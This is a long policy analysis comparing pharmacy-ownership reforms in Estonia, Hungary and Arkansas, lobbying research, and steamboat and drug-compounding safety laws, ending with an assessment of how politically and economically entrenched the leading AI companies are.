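In a typical transfer, the wholesaler's group sold a shopping-centre pharmacy to a pharmacist, sometimes with a loan. Few pharmacists had the €200,000 or €300,000 they might need, and Helme said banks were reluctant to lend it. The group kept its lease from the shopping centre and sublet the premises to the pharmacist. The pharmacist also signed a franchise contract, which provided the brand, marketing and help with staffing. In return, the pharmacy had to take part in joint purchasing and advertising campaigns. If the franchise contract ended, the sublease usually ended too.

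The pharmacist could therefore leave the franchise at any time, but would probably lose the premises. Every franchised pharmacy in the survey said it was free to leave, but the Authority could not find one that had left in the previous three years and carried on independently. In the survey, 81% of the pharmacies said their lease did not depend on another contract. The contracts showed that such links were common, so a survey alone would have missed them, even though they were the most important means of control.

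Of the franchised pharmacies, 72% sublet their premises, compared with none of the six others. None of those six was in a shopping centre or hospital, where pharmacies have the highest sales.

In Estonia, medicine supply still followed the old ownership ties. Four franchises covered 444 of the country's 476 pharmacies in January 2024, and most pharmacies surveyed bought overwhelmingly from the wholesaler associated with their brand.

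| Franchise | Pharmacies | Main wholesaler | Average share of goods bought from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apotheka | 163 | Magnum | 94% |
| Benu | 134 | Tamro | 84% |
| Südameapteek | 74 | Magnum | 89% |
| Euroapteek | 73 | Baltfarma | 70% |

No pharmacy reported a contractual duty to buy from a particular wholesaler. When the Authority asked pharmacies why they bought from a particular one, 34 mentioned convenience, 23 said prices were the same elsewhere, and 19 mentioned discounts or bonuses. Many used software that reordered stock automatically, but the Authority found no system that chose the cheapest wholesaler. Pharmacies outside the franchises also bought 81% of their goods from one supplier, so the purchasing figures are weaker evidence of control than the leases.

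Estonia's reform changed who owned pharmacies but left in place price rules that gave even an independent pharmacist little reason to shop around among wholesalers. The state caps the percentage that a wholesaler may add to a medicine's price, but ignores money that the manufacturer pays back. If a wholesaler buys a medicine for €100, adds the permitted 3%, and later gets €30 back from the manufacturer, it makes €33. Wholesalers therefore compete for the largest rebates from manufacturers, while charging pharmacies much the same prices.

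The profits may also have stayed with the wholesalers. Pharmacy companies founded since 2020 had lower margins than older ones in the same franchise, while Tamro's operating profit rose from €3.6 million in 2020 to €6.0 million in 2022. Estonia's submission to the OECD's *Competition in the Healthcare Sector* (2025) suggests the system could allow wholesalers and franchisors to extract profits from pharmacies. But this is unproven, because new businesses often earn less than old ones and the Authority could not assess the effect on the whole Magnum group.

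Magnum's share of the wholesale market rose from 28.6% in 2019 to 46.4% in 2022, and Tamro's rose from 29% to 33.2%, which gave them about 80% combined. The reform may not have caused the increase, because the third-largest wholesaler, which had a 21.6% share in 2019, left the market during those years.

The Authority's evidence from the contracts is convincing, although the Authority was not a neutral judge. It had opposed the ownership rules since 2015, and its director predicted in 2020 that they would change little.

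### Why the evasion was legal

The law barred wholesalers from having "dominant influence" over a pharmacy, a competition-law term for the power to determine another company's most important decisions, such as its budget or who sits on its board. An ordinary franchise does not give the franchisor that power. In late 2020 the Authority reported that it had checked 100 pharmacies and found no unlawful control. Some had the franchisor's lawyers or employees on their boards (ERR's *Competition watchdog*), but the pharmacist could legally replace the board at any time.

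In March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not rely on the ownership register alone and also had to consider a pharmacy's economic, organisational and legal ties. An independent pharmacy had challenged the transfer of a competitor's licence, and its law firm, RASK, expected the ruling to affect every pharmacy in the country. But the ruling had changed little by 2024. The Authority still had not found a case where someone other than the pharmacist held the pharmacist's strategic powers. It also could not demand documents in these licensing cases, or open a case unless the State Agency of Medicines asked it to.

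The Authority therefore recommended replacing the test with rules written for pharmacies:

- Limits on tying premises, software or staff to a franchise contract.
- A ban on serving on a pharmacy's board while working for, owning or helping to run a wholesaler or franchisor.
- Ordering systems that are open to every wholesaler and can compare their offers automatically, or a single system run by the state.
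- Full information for the officials who decide on licences.

It also proposed that wholesalers compete on price, perhaps through sealed bids, so that manufacturers' discounts would reach patients. These proposals deal with the contracts that parliament had overlooked. The first proposal would probably matter most, because a pharmacist who can keep the premises can credibly threaten to change supplier.

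The government has shown little interest. In February 2025 the Ministry of Social Affairs replied that the law already required wholesalers to offer pharmacies equal terms and that a new ordering system was not a priority. It pointed to a separate bill that would let hospital pharmacies import medicines, which could put some pressure on wholesalers' prices.

Its next major proposal was about access. The Estonian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Estonia Opens the Door to New Pharmacy Solutions* (2026) proposed dispensing machines, new rules for preparing medicines and a larger role for hospital pharmacies. The government sent the bill to parliament in November 2026, and the machines could be in use by the following spring (Meditsiiniuudised, *Apteegiautomaadid võivad Eestis kasutusele tulla tuleva aasta kevadel*, 2026). Pharmacists fear that the machines will take business from rural shops (Daily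 Baltic, *Pharmacists warn medicine machines could hasten rural pharmacy closures*, 2026). The machines would not separate a pharmacy's lease from its franchise.

### Hungary's quicker reversal

Hungary passed a law in 2006 that made it easier to open pharmacies. *The Effect of Law for Economical Use of Medications 2006* (Boncz, Donka-Verebes and Oberfrank, 2012) reports 2,030 pharmacies that year and 2,576 in 2010, an increase of 27%. The number rose by 43% in cities of more than 100,000 people and fell in villages with fewer than 2,000. As in the countries that Vogler and colleagues studied, the new pharmacies opened where there were already plenty of customers.

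A new Hungarian government took office in 2010 with a two-thirds majority and reversed the country's permissive rules on pharmacy ownership. Under rules introduced in 2011, outside investors had to appoint a local pharmacist as director and sell at least 25% of each pharmacy to pharmacists by January 2014, and at least 51% by 2017. No pharmacist could own more than four pharmacies. Chains from Hungary and elsewhere in Europe lobbied against the rules, but parliament kept making them stricter.

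Selling in stages had an advantage over Estonia's single deadline because officials could see by early 2014 which investors were complying, with three years left to act. Each pharmacy would also have a pharmacist who had already paid for a quarter of it and so, as Coate and Morris's model implies, had a reason to defend the strict rule. Estonian pharmacists who hoped to buy did not yet own a stake to protect.

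Hungary probably succeeded partly because its chains had only had four years to grow. The country had only about a quarter more pharmacies in 2010 than in 2006, so many pharmacists still knew how to run a business. Estonian wholesalers had been buying pharmacies and signing leases for nearly twenty years, yet Estonia's parliament also passed a strict law. Hungary's government also had an unusually large majority, and many of the owners it confronted were foreign companies with little support among voters.

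Hungary's reform mainly served local pharmacists. EPhEU, a European pharmacists' organisation, says in its profile of the country that the express purpose was to protect them by excluding chains, most of which were foreign. American railways had used limits on trucks in much the same way. Patients may have benefited from more independent advice, but changing who owns pharmacies does not reopen those that villages have lost.

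Hungary's success is also less certain than its share rules suggest. Investors could keep up to 49% of a pharmacy, while Estonia's wholesalers could keep no stake at all. The EPhEU profile describes the 2017 deadline as still to come, so its statement that the sales would put every pharmacy under a local pharmacist's control is a prediction. As in Estonia, only the pharmacies' leases, loans and supply contracts could show who controlled them after the sales.

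### Arkansas and the drug-benefit managers

In the United States, some of the most powerful pharmacy owners are pharmacy benefit managers, or PBMs. Insurers and employers hire them to run their drug coverage. A PBM decides which medicines a plan covers, negotiates rebates with manufacturers and sets how much a pharmacy receives for each prescription. PBMs moved into pharmacy through mail-order services and mergers. In 2007, the pharmacy chain CVS bought the PBM Caremark. The three largest PBMs, CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, now handle about 80% of US prescriptions, and all three have sister companies that dispense medicines.

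A PBM whose group owns pharmacies also sets what competing pharmacies are paid. Suppose a medicine costs a pharmacy $50 and the PBM pays $48 for it. An independent pharmacy loses $2 on every sale. A pharmacy in the PBM's group also loses $2, but the group as a whole loses nothing if the PBM keeps what it saves by paying less. The companies reply that common ownership reduces costs and makes it easier to coordinate a patient's care.

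Arkansas first regulated payments, with a 2015 law that required PBMs to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid for a medicine. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020. In April 2025 the state went much further with Act 624, which banned PBMs from owning pharmacies in Arkansas, directly or through another company, from 1 January 2026. The ban also covered mail-order pharmacies that sent medicines into the state. CVS said it would have to close its 23 pharmacies in Arkansas.

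CVS, Express Scripts and others sued. On 28 July 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the ban before it took effect. The judge thought the ban probably discriminated against companies from other states, which the US Constitution generally forbids, and probably conflicted with federal law on health insurance for military families. These findings were provisional, and Arkansas appealed.

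Hungary and Estonia had a stronger legal basis for restricting pharmacy ownership than an American state would. Vogler and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice has accepted such restrictions to protect public health, even though they keep out investors from elsewhere in the EU. An American state has less freedom to restrict companies that operate nationally, particularly if its legislators appear to be protecting local businesses.

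If Arkansas wins, its ban on PBMs owning pharmacies would remove their reason to favour their own shops. But PBMs would still decide which pharmacies an insurance plan's members could use and how much each one received, so independent pharmacists would still depend on PBM contracts. Arkansas's 2015 law regulates part of those contracts directly and has already survived in court.

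## What separated the reforms that held from those that failed?

A judge blocked Arkansas's pharmacy ban before it took effect. Estonia's ban did take effect, but the wholesalers kept most of their control. The table lists these attempts with the others. The years run from a government's first formal move against firms already in the market to the date a rule became binding on them.

| Case | Years to a binding rule | How incumbents resisted | What broke the resistance | What incumbents kept |
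|---|---|---|---|---|
| US for-profit colleges | 15 (2010 proposal to 2025 statute) | Lobbying, lawsuits and a friendlier administration | Congress put a test for nearly every type of college into a tax law | An easier test than the 2023 rule, and Pell Grants for many failing programmes |
| Australian vocational loans | Under 2 (2015 to 2017) | Little united resistance | Runaway cost, and a new scheme that private colleges had to apply to join | Smaller loans, for approved colleges only |
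| Mexican telecoms | 17 (1997 finding to 2014 order) | Amparo suits that suspended orders | A pact between parties with enough votes to amend the constitution | More than half of the mobile market |
| Indian mobile licences | 4 (2008 issue to 2012 judgment) | A defence in court | Proof that the ministry had allocated the licences unlawfully | Nothing under the cancelled licences; older operators kept theirs |
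| Estonian pharmacies | 6 (2014 law to 2020 deadline) | Refusal to sell, while parliament debated repeal | An opposition party that voted as a bloc | Leases, franchises and most of the supply |
| Hungarian pharmacies | 3 (2011 rules to first forced sales in 2014) | Lobbying | A government with a two-thirds majority | Up to 49% of each pharmacy |
| Arkansas PBM pharmacies | None reached by the July 2025 injunction | A federal lawsuit | Nothing by that date | Their pharmacies |

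Some of these dates are debatable. The 2014 US college rule was in force for a while, but no programme lost aid under it, so the count continues to 2025. The figure for India is the age of the licences when the court cancelled them.

### Five explanations

Incumbent power only partly explains these outcomes. Mexico, the US colleges, and the young and divided Australian colleges fit the pattern of stronger incumbents holding out longer. But América Móvil still had about 70% of Mexico's telephone market when it lost in 2013, and Estonia's pharmacy chains lost two votes on repeal even though they owned or partnered with about 90% of the country's pharmacies. In both countries the outcome depended on dealings between political parties, which the companies could not control.

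Incumbent power explains the last column much better. Estonia's wholesalers held the leases, and Telmex had the network its rivals needed, so both remained strong after the law changed. An incumbent's strength may therefore predict how much will change after a law passes better than it predicts whether the law will pass.

Whether the harm was hidden explains little about which reforms held. Australian officials heard complaints about recruiters in 2012, and Noll criticised the Telmex monopoly when Mexico created it. Governments sometimes lacked a measurement that would survive a challenge. The US department lost its 2011 rule because it could not justify one number.

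A country's dependence on the incumbent affected the kind of reform more than its speed. India could cancel licences, but Mexico and Estonia had to keep the service running, so they needed rules that changed how the companies operated. Such rules are easier to evade than a cancelled licence.

New governments brought the reforms in Hungary and Mexico, but new governments also stopped the US college rule in 2017 and abolished Mexico's independent regulator in 2024. A change of government is therefore a good sign that policy may move, but it doesn't show in which direction.

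Judges delayed reform in Mexico and the United States, including Arkansas, but India's Supreme Court carried it out. Mexico provides the most useful comparison. Delay helped Telmex before 2013 but hurt its sister company Telcel afterwards, once judges could no longer suspend the regulator's orders. The regulator also became more independent at that time, so the reform's success was not due to the court rule alone.

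### Why well-known cases mislead

These sectors are in the table because people had already written about the fights over them, so the table can't be used to estimate how often incumbents block reform, though it can show how they do it. Suppose legislators try to tighten the rules in 100 industries and succeed in 80. If half the failures become well known, but only one in twenty of the successes, a researcher will hear about ten failures and four successes, and reform will look unlikely even though it usually works.

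There is also an error in the other direction, because some industries may be so strong that nobody proposes a rule, which leaves no failed bill to study.

The famous fights are unusual. Baumgartner and Leech used more than 19,000 US lobbying reports to examine a random sample of 137 issues. The busiest 5% of issues attracted over 45% of the lobbying, and the quietest half attracted less than 3%. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, while eight issues involved more than 300 each.

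### What happened to 98 ordinary issues

To avoid choosing famous cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009) drew organisations at random from the reports that US lobbyists must file, with the most active ones more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, however obscure. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, including trade with China and how much Medicaid paid social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

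After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, that number had fallen to 58, with modest changes on 13 issues and significant changes on 27. Most issues therefore saw no change, but the changes that did happen were usually significant.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47%. Across eight kinds of resources, including members and allies in government, the side with more won between 45% and 56% of the time. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of success and failure.

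Only 19 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied had one side that was far richer than the other. They offer two main reasons. Rich organisations often work alongside poor ones, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to oppose a tax on phone calls, and when one rich group mobilises, another tends to mobilise against it. The far richer side won six times out of seven when it was defending existing policy, but only five times out of twelve when it wanted a change, about the same as the 41% rate of change across all the issues. The numbers are small, but money seems to help more in stopping a change than in obtaining one.

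A statistical model that Baumgartner and colleagues fitted to the same issues supports the same conclusion. A side defending existing policy had a 76% chance of success after two years with a fairly low resource advantage and a 94% chance with a fairly high one. The president's position mattered more. A policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change and a 29% chance when it was, although the administration pushed for change on only twelve issues.

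This is less reassuring about entrenchment than it seems, because an industry that won permissive rules years ago only has to defend them, and the comparison leaves out its earlier spending. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) similarly argues that a few top interests can regularly get their way and then spend heavily to protect what they have, even if total spending on each side usually cancels out.

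The sample also cannot show how often tightening fails. It covers every kind of federal issue, including changes that businesses wanted, and it probably undercounts disputes that took place only in courts or agencies. It records whether policy changed, so Estonia's pharmacy law would probably have counted as a significant change despite the leases.

Several of the 98 issues did involve stricter rules, including two from the end of the Clinton administration. One cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%, which forced refineries to buy expensive equipment. It survived the change of president in 2001, and the new administration later extended it to diesel. The other required employers to reduce physical strain injuries at work. Congress and the new president repealed it within months, before it took effect. Car manufacturers had sided with environmentalists against the refineries, whereas many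 business groups had united against the injury rule while labour unions defended it. A rival industry helped the sulphur rule last, much as the railways had helped keep limits on trucks.

### Steamboats

Disasters can give a reform the attention it otherwise lacks. Exploding steamboat boilers killed an estimated 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848 and led to the first federal safety regulation. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces how Congress responded. An explosion in New York harbour in 1824 killed 13 people and prompted a bill that did not pass. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid for experiments on boilers, but a safety bill failed in 1832. Congress passed a law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati.

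That law required inspections twice a year but did not specify what an inspector should check. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

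Congress took another 14 years to strengthen the law. In the eight months before it did so, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new Act created a federal inspection service, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. Owners on the western rivers supported a new system partly because the government would pay for inspections. They also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence.

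The 1852 steamboat safety law worked, but the 1838 law apparently did not. Langlois and colleagues compared explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew, and found no measurable effect from the earlier law. In 1853, the explosion rate was about a quarter of what they would have expected without the later law. By 1860 it was a little over half the expected rate, because better boilers, pumps and gauges would have made steamboats safer even without the law. They suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

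The 1852 Act still created no strong central authority and set no limit on passenger numbers. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. Six years later Congress gave a central service the power to set safety rules, apply the same standards everywhere and limit passengers, but only on steam vessels.

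### The meningitis outbreak of 2012

Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for patients who cannot use a standard product, such as a child who needs a liquid instead of a pill. US states regulate them, and their products do not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the early 2000s some were making large batches and shipping them nationwide. Congress had tried in 1997 to separate mixing for individual patients from large-scale manufacturing, but the Supreme Court struck down part of that law in 2002, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest still applied.

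Officials knew that compounded drugs could be dangerous. CHEManager's *How Compounding Pharmacies Rallied Patients to Fight Regulation* (2012) describes an FDA survey in which 10 of 29 compounded drugs failed at least one quality test. An FDA official told senators about the survey in 2003, shortly before Congress blocked a plan for an advisory committee on compounding. A stronger bill in 2007 would have limited shipments between states and set requirements for sterile drugs, but it never reached the Senate floor.

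The industry won with little money. Its trade association spent only $260,000 on lobbying in 2007, but every congressional district had a compounding pharmacy, which gave the industry the geographic coverage that Callander lists as a source of power. Pharmacists visited their representatives, and parents of autistic children put heavy pressure on the bill's sponsor because they feared losing treatments. Large drug manufacturers could have been powerful opponents, but after 1997 they did little because compounders took so little of their business.

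The New England Compounding Center drew at least 52 reports of harm or defective products between 2002 and 2012 (Senate HELP Committee, *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority*, 2013). The FDA sent the company a warning letter but never sought a court order to stop it. Unclear law, slow agency lawyers and poor internal procedures were all part of the reason. In 2012 the company shipped contaminated steroid injections that infected 753 people in 20 states and killed 64 of them (Carpenter, *Opportunities to Improve the Compounding Quality Act*, 2023).

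Congress passed a law in November 2013, about 14 months after the investigation began and ten years after the failed 2003 attempt. The law created a category of "outsourcing facility" that may compound drugs in bulk under FDA supervision, but it made registration voluntary. FDAnews' *Compounders Escape Mandatory FDA Inspection Oversight* notes that Congress had rejected the agency's request for compulsory oversight, so a compounder could choose to stay under state supervision. The FDA tried to make up for this by urging hospitals to buy only from registered facilities.

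*Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter, objected that the law had legalised a lower standard of drug manufacturing, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *Oversight Improves After Contaminated Compounded Drugs Killed Dozens, but Risks Remain* (2017) concluded that patients were safer than before. The industry later backed a bill to reverse the law, according to Public Citizen's *A Dangerous Proposal to Roll Back Pharmacy Compounding Rules*. The law was still in force in 2023, when Carpenter found that the government had not finished implementing it.

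Looking only at disasters that led to reform overstates how often they do. The *Helen McGregor* steamboat disaster led to a study but no law. The Senate committee's staff linked large compounders to at least 25 deaths between 2001 and 2011, but those deaths did not lead Congress to act. Steamboats and compounding also killed many people at once, from causes that investigators could trace. Student debt and high phone bills do their damage slowly, so reformers in those industries may never have a comparable disaster to prompt change.

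### What carries over to another industry

The best-supported finding is that knowing about a harm is not enough to produce a binding rule. This was true for Australian loans, compounded drugs and steamboats, under very different governments and over nearly two centuries. Reformers in a new industry should expect to need a political opening as well as evidence.

There is also good reason to examine what incumbents still control after a new law passes, as well as the law's text. Estonia provides the best evidence because officials there read the contracts. In Mexico and in US compounding, the law also left companies with a strong position or a way to avoid the stricter rules.

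Baumgartner and colleagues' results reliably describe Washington around 2000. Defenders of existing policy probably have an advantage elsewhere too, since most legislatures have more proposals than time, but the exact percentages do not apply elsewhere. The evidence for keeping rules in force during a lawsuit comes mainly from Mexico, though any company that profits from delay would have much the same incentive.

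The table does not show how long reform will take or whether a younger industry will always be easier to regulate. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan even where one is likely. Steamboats did not come under a strong central inspection service until 47 years after the first failed bill.

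## How entrenched are the leading AI companies?

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots, at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times that of a year earlier, but it made a net loss of $80.7 billion.

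Fast growth does not by itself make a company hard to regulate. Telmex could resist regulation because its rivals needed its network, and Estonia's wholesalers could because they controlled the pharmacies' leases. AI companies have plenty of money, but most do not yet have a comparable hold on their market.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

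Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

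Anthropic therefore spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue. For-profit colleges spent more than $16 million fighting the 2010 proposal on student aid, so AI companies could afford to spend much more on lobbying than they do now. The lobbying totals cover every subject a company raises with the government, including contracts and exports, and some of the money pays for lobbying in favour of regulation.

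### Election spending

The industry has spent far more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The two main networks want opposite things. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. It had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

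Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

| Race | Money from AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
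| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
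| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York when Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the result is hard to see as a clear victory for either side's spending.

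AI groups then mostly avoided close contests. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so their overall win rate would be a poor measure of their influence. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC they took as their model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

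Most of the AI-backed Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever network had supported them. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in the same election. The national swing probably explains more of these defeats than AI does.

Some of the money's influence also doesn't show up in election results. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may likewise hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. But the fear fades if the money appears to fail, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the election with just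 over $20 million in the bank.

### Voters and data centres

Industry money also gave candidates something to campaign against. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. Tech Oversight also claims that the message wins votes, but this deserves some caution because the group campaigns for tighter rules.

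Many voters seem to care about AI without voting on it alone. When a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as their most important, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites another poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though more people chose corruption or the cost of living.

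Opposition is much stronger where companies want to build data centres. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November. Olson's theory helps explain this, because the people near a proposed site are a small group with a lot to lose. Callander counts geographic coverage as a political strength, but data centres spread the industry's opponents across the country as well as its investment. Still, the neighbours mainly object to the buildings. A town can block a data centre without making any AI model safer, and the company can look for another town.

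### Where the companies disagree

Because the two networks are split, reformers have a wealthy ally, which consumer groups fighting the for-profit colleges never had. In this respect, AI regulation resembles most of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied, where neither side was far richer. The safety side also gets money from outside Public First. Another group, Tomorrow Together, backs candidates who support rules for AI and data centres, and its candidates won all six races in which it spent money.

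Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies have no need to capture the rules because they wrote them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* similarly warns that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. A company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer the version that is most expensive for its rivals.

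The safety side's funding also depends partly on Anthropic, which will soon have to answer to public shareholders. The other side includes more than one network. Meta set up its own super PAC in 2025 to fight AI regulation, according to Datamation's *Meta Launches AI Super PAC to Fight Regulation Laws* (2025).

### How much does the economy rely on the boom?

AI sales are still a small share of the US economy. According to Campaign Legal Center, the US AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures has already passed $100 billion in 2026. $100 billion is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

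The industry matters more to the stock market. Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by making the chips AI needs, so a sharp fall in AI shares would hurt many ordinary savers.

Such a fall would leave AI companies with less money to spend on politics, but it could also make politicians afraid of causing a deeper one. Coate and Morris's model suggests that companies will fight harder once they have paid for their data centres, even if the investment disappoints. Public listings could add shareholders to the defenders of light rules. If pension funds buy Anthropic shares at a price based on light rules, they will lose money when the rules tighten, like the last buyer of a taxi licence in Tullock's account.

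### Can customers leave?

More than a billion people use AI, and government agencies rely on it too. Campaign Legal Center notes that Palantir, for example, builds AI systems for these agencies, including in defence.

But people can depend on AI without depending on one AI company. Most Mexicans had no alternative to Telmex in the 1990s, whereas a person who loses access to one chatbot can open another. Businesses find it harder to move because they have built their software, instructions and working habits around a particular model, and the R Street Institute reports that they complain of high switching costs.

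*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to show how lock-in weakens oversight. In the model, a customer monitors an AI supplier only if finding a problem will do some good. If leaving is expensive, the customer has little leverage, so it monitors less. The supplier then expects to get away with more and does less to prevent harm, while still producing all the paperwork that customers require.

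In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing to prevent it. When switching is expensive, a customer with evidence of harm can recover only a tenth of its loss, and the chance of harm is 37%. When switching is cheaper, the customer can recover half, and the chance of harm falls to 27%. Dependence on a supplier can therefore cause harm long before a government tries to change the rules.

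A ban on a widely used model would also be slow to carry out because companies depend on it. A company adopts a model one product at a time, when it sees an advantage, but a ban would require it to find and replace every copy by a deadline, including those inside software it bought from others.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some developers release open-weight models by publishing the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer. They can also copy it or train it further to remove its safeguards.

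If a company keeps its model's weights private, customers send their requests to its computers. A regulator can order the company to change the model, refuse certain users or switch it off, and the order takes effect for everyone. Once the company publishes the weights, it can withdraw the original download, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines and may not know who has them.

A government can still restrict the use of open-weight models by forbidding large companies to use them and by regulating the data centres that rent out computers powerful enough to run the biggest ones. These measures would reach most large businesses but probably not a criminal group with its own hardware. Most users will also switch to newer models over time, but an old model that can help someone commit a serious crime will remain just as capable of doing so.

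Gans's case for fast adoption relied on being able to reverse it, but publishing a model's weights immediately makes adoption harder to reverse. This problem has little to do with corporate power, because the model would stay in circulation even if its developer went bankrupt or came to support strict rules. Regulators would also face a harder task than Estonia and Mexico, which knew which companies they had to control.

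### Few legal rights, but few conditions

Most AI companies don't need a licence to develop or sell a model. They hold ordinary rights, such as ownership of their computers and contracts with customers, and can challenge new rules in court. But no government has promised them a monopoly, as Mexico promised Telmex, or a long licence with guaranteed terms. A legislature that imposed new duties on them would therefore break fewer promises, and they would have weaker grounds for compensation than companies with such guarantees.

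However, an AI regulator also has fewer powers, because AI companies hold no licences that it could refuse to renew or add conditions to. Australia removed many bad colleges by making them all apply again, but a government cannot make AI companies reapply for a permission they never needed. Biber and Ruhl's account of permits would predict this weakness in an exemption. On balance, the absence of licences probably helps incumbents, because a legislature must first win a political fight to create the powers that a licensing agency would already have.

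Companies also control much of the evidence about the risks of their AI models. Burnat and Davidson note that even under the EU's AI Act, which demands extensive documentation, developers keep control of much of their training data, test methods and records of attempts to make models misbehave. A regulator that wants to justify a strict rule may have to rely on the company's own account of the risk.

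Data centres are an exception because they usually need local planning permission and a connection to the power grid. That gives towns and electricity regulators some control over the industry's growth, though not much over what the models do.

### The China argument

AI companies can also argue that strict rules would hand the lead to China. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Donors to the industry's super PACs give the same reason for their spending, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The older industries mostly lacked such an argument, since no rival power would have gained if, for example, Estonia had closed its pharmacy chains.

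The argument has some merit. American law doesn't bind developers in China, and a large lead in AI could bring military and economic advantages. The argument can also persuade legislators who have no AI jobs in their district and receive no campaign money from the AI industry.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the case for deregulating to stay ahead in AI depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that going faster makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. A lead of a few months may not justify giving up safeguards permanently, but it has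 lasted longer than Abiri's figures might suggest.

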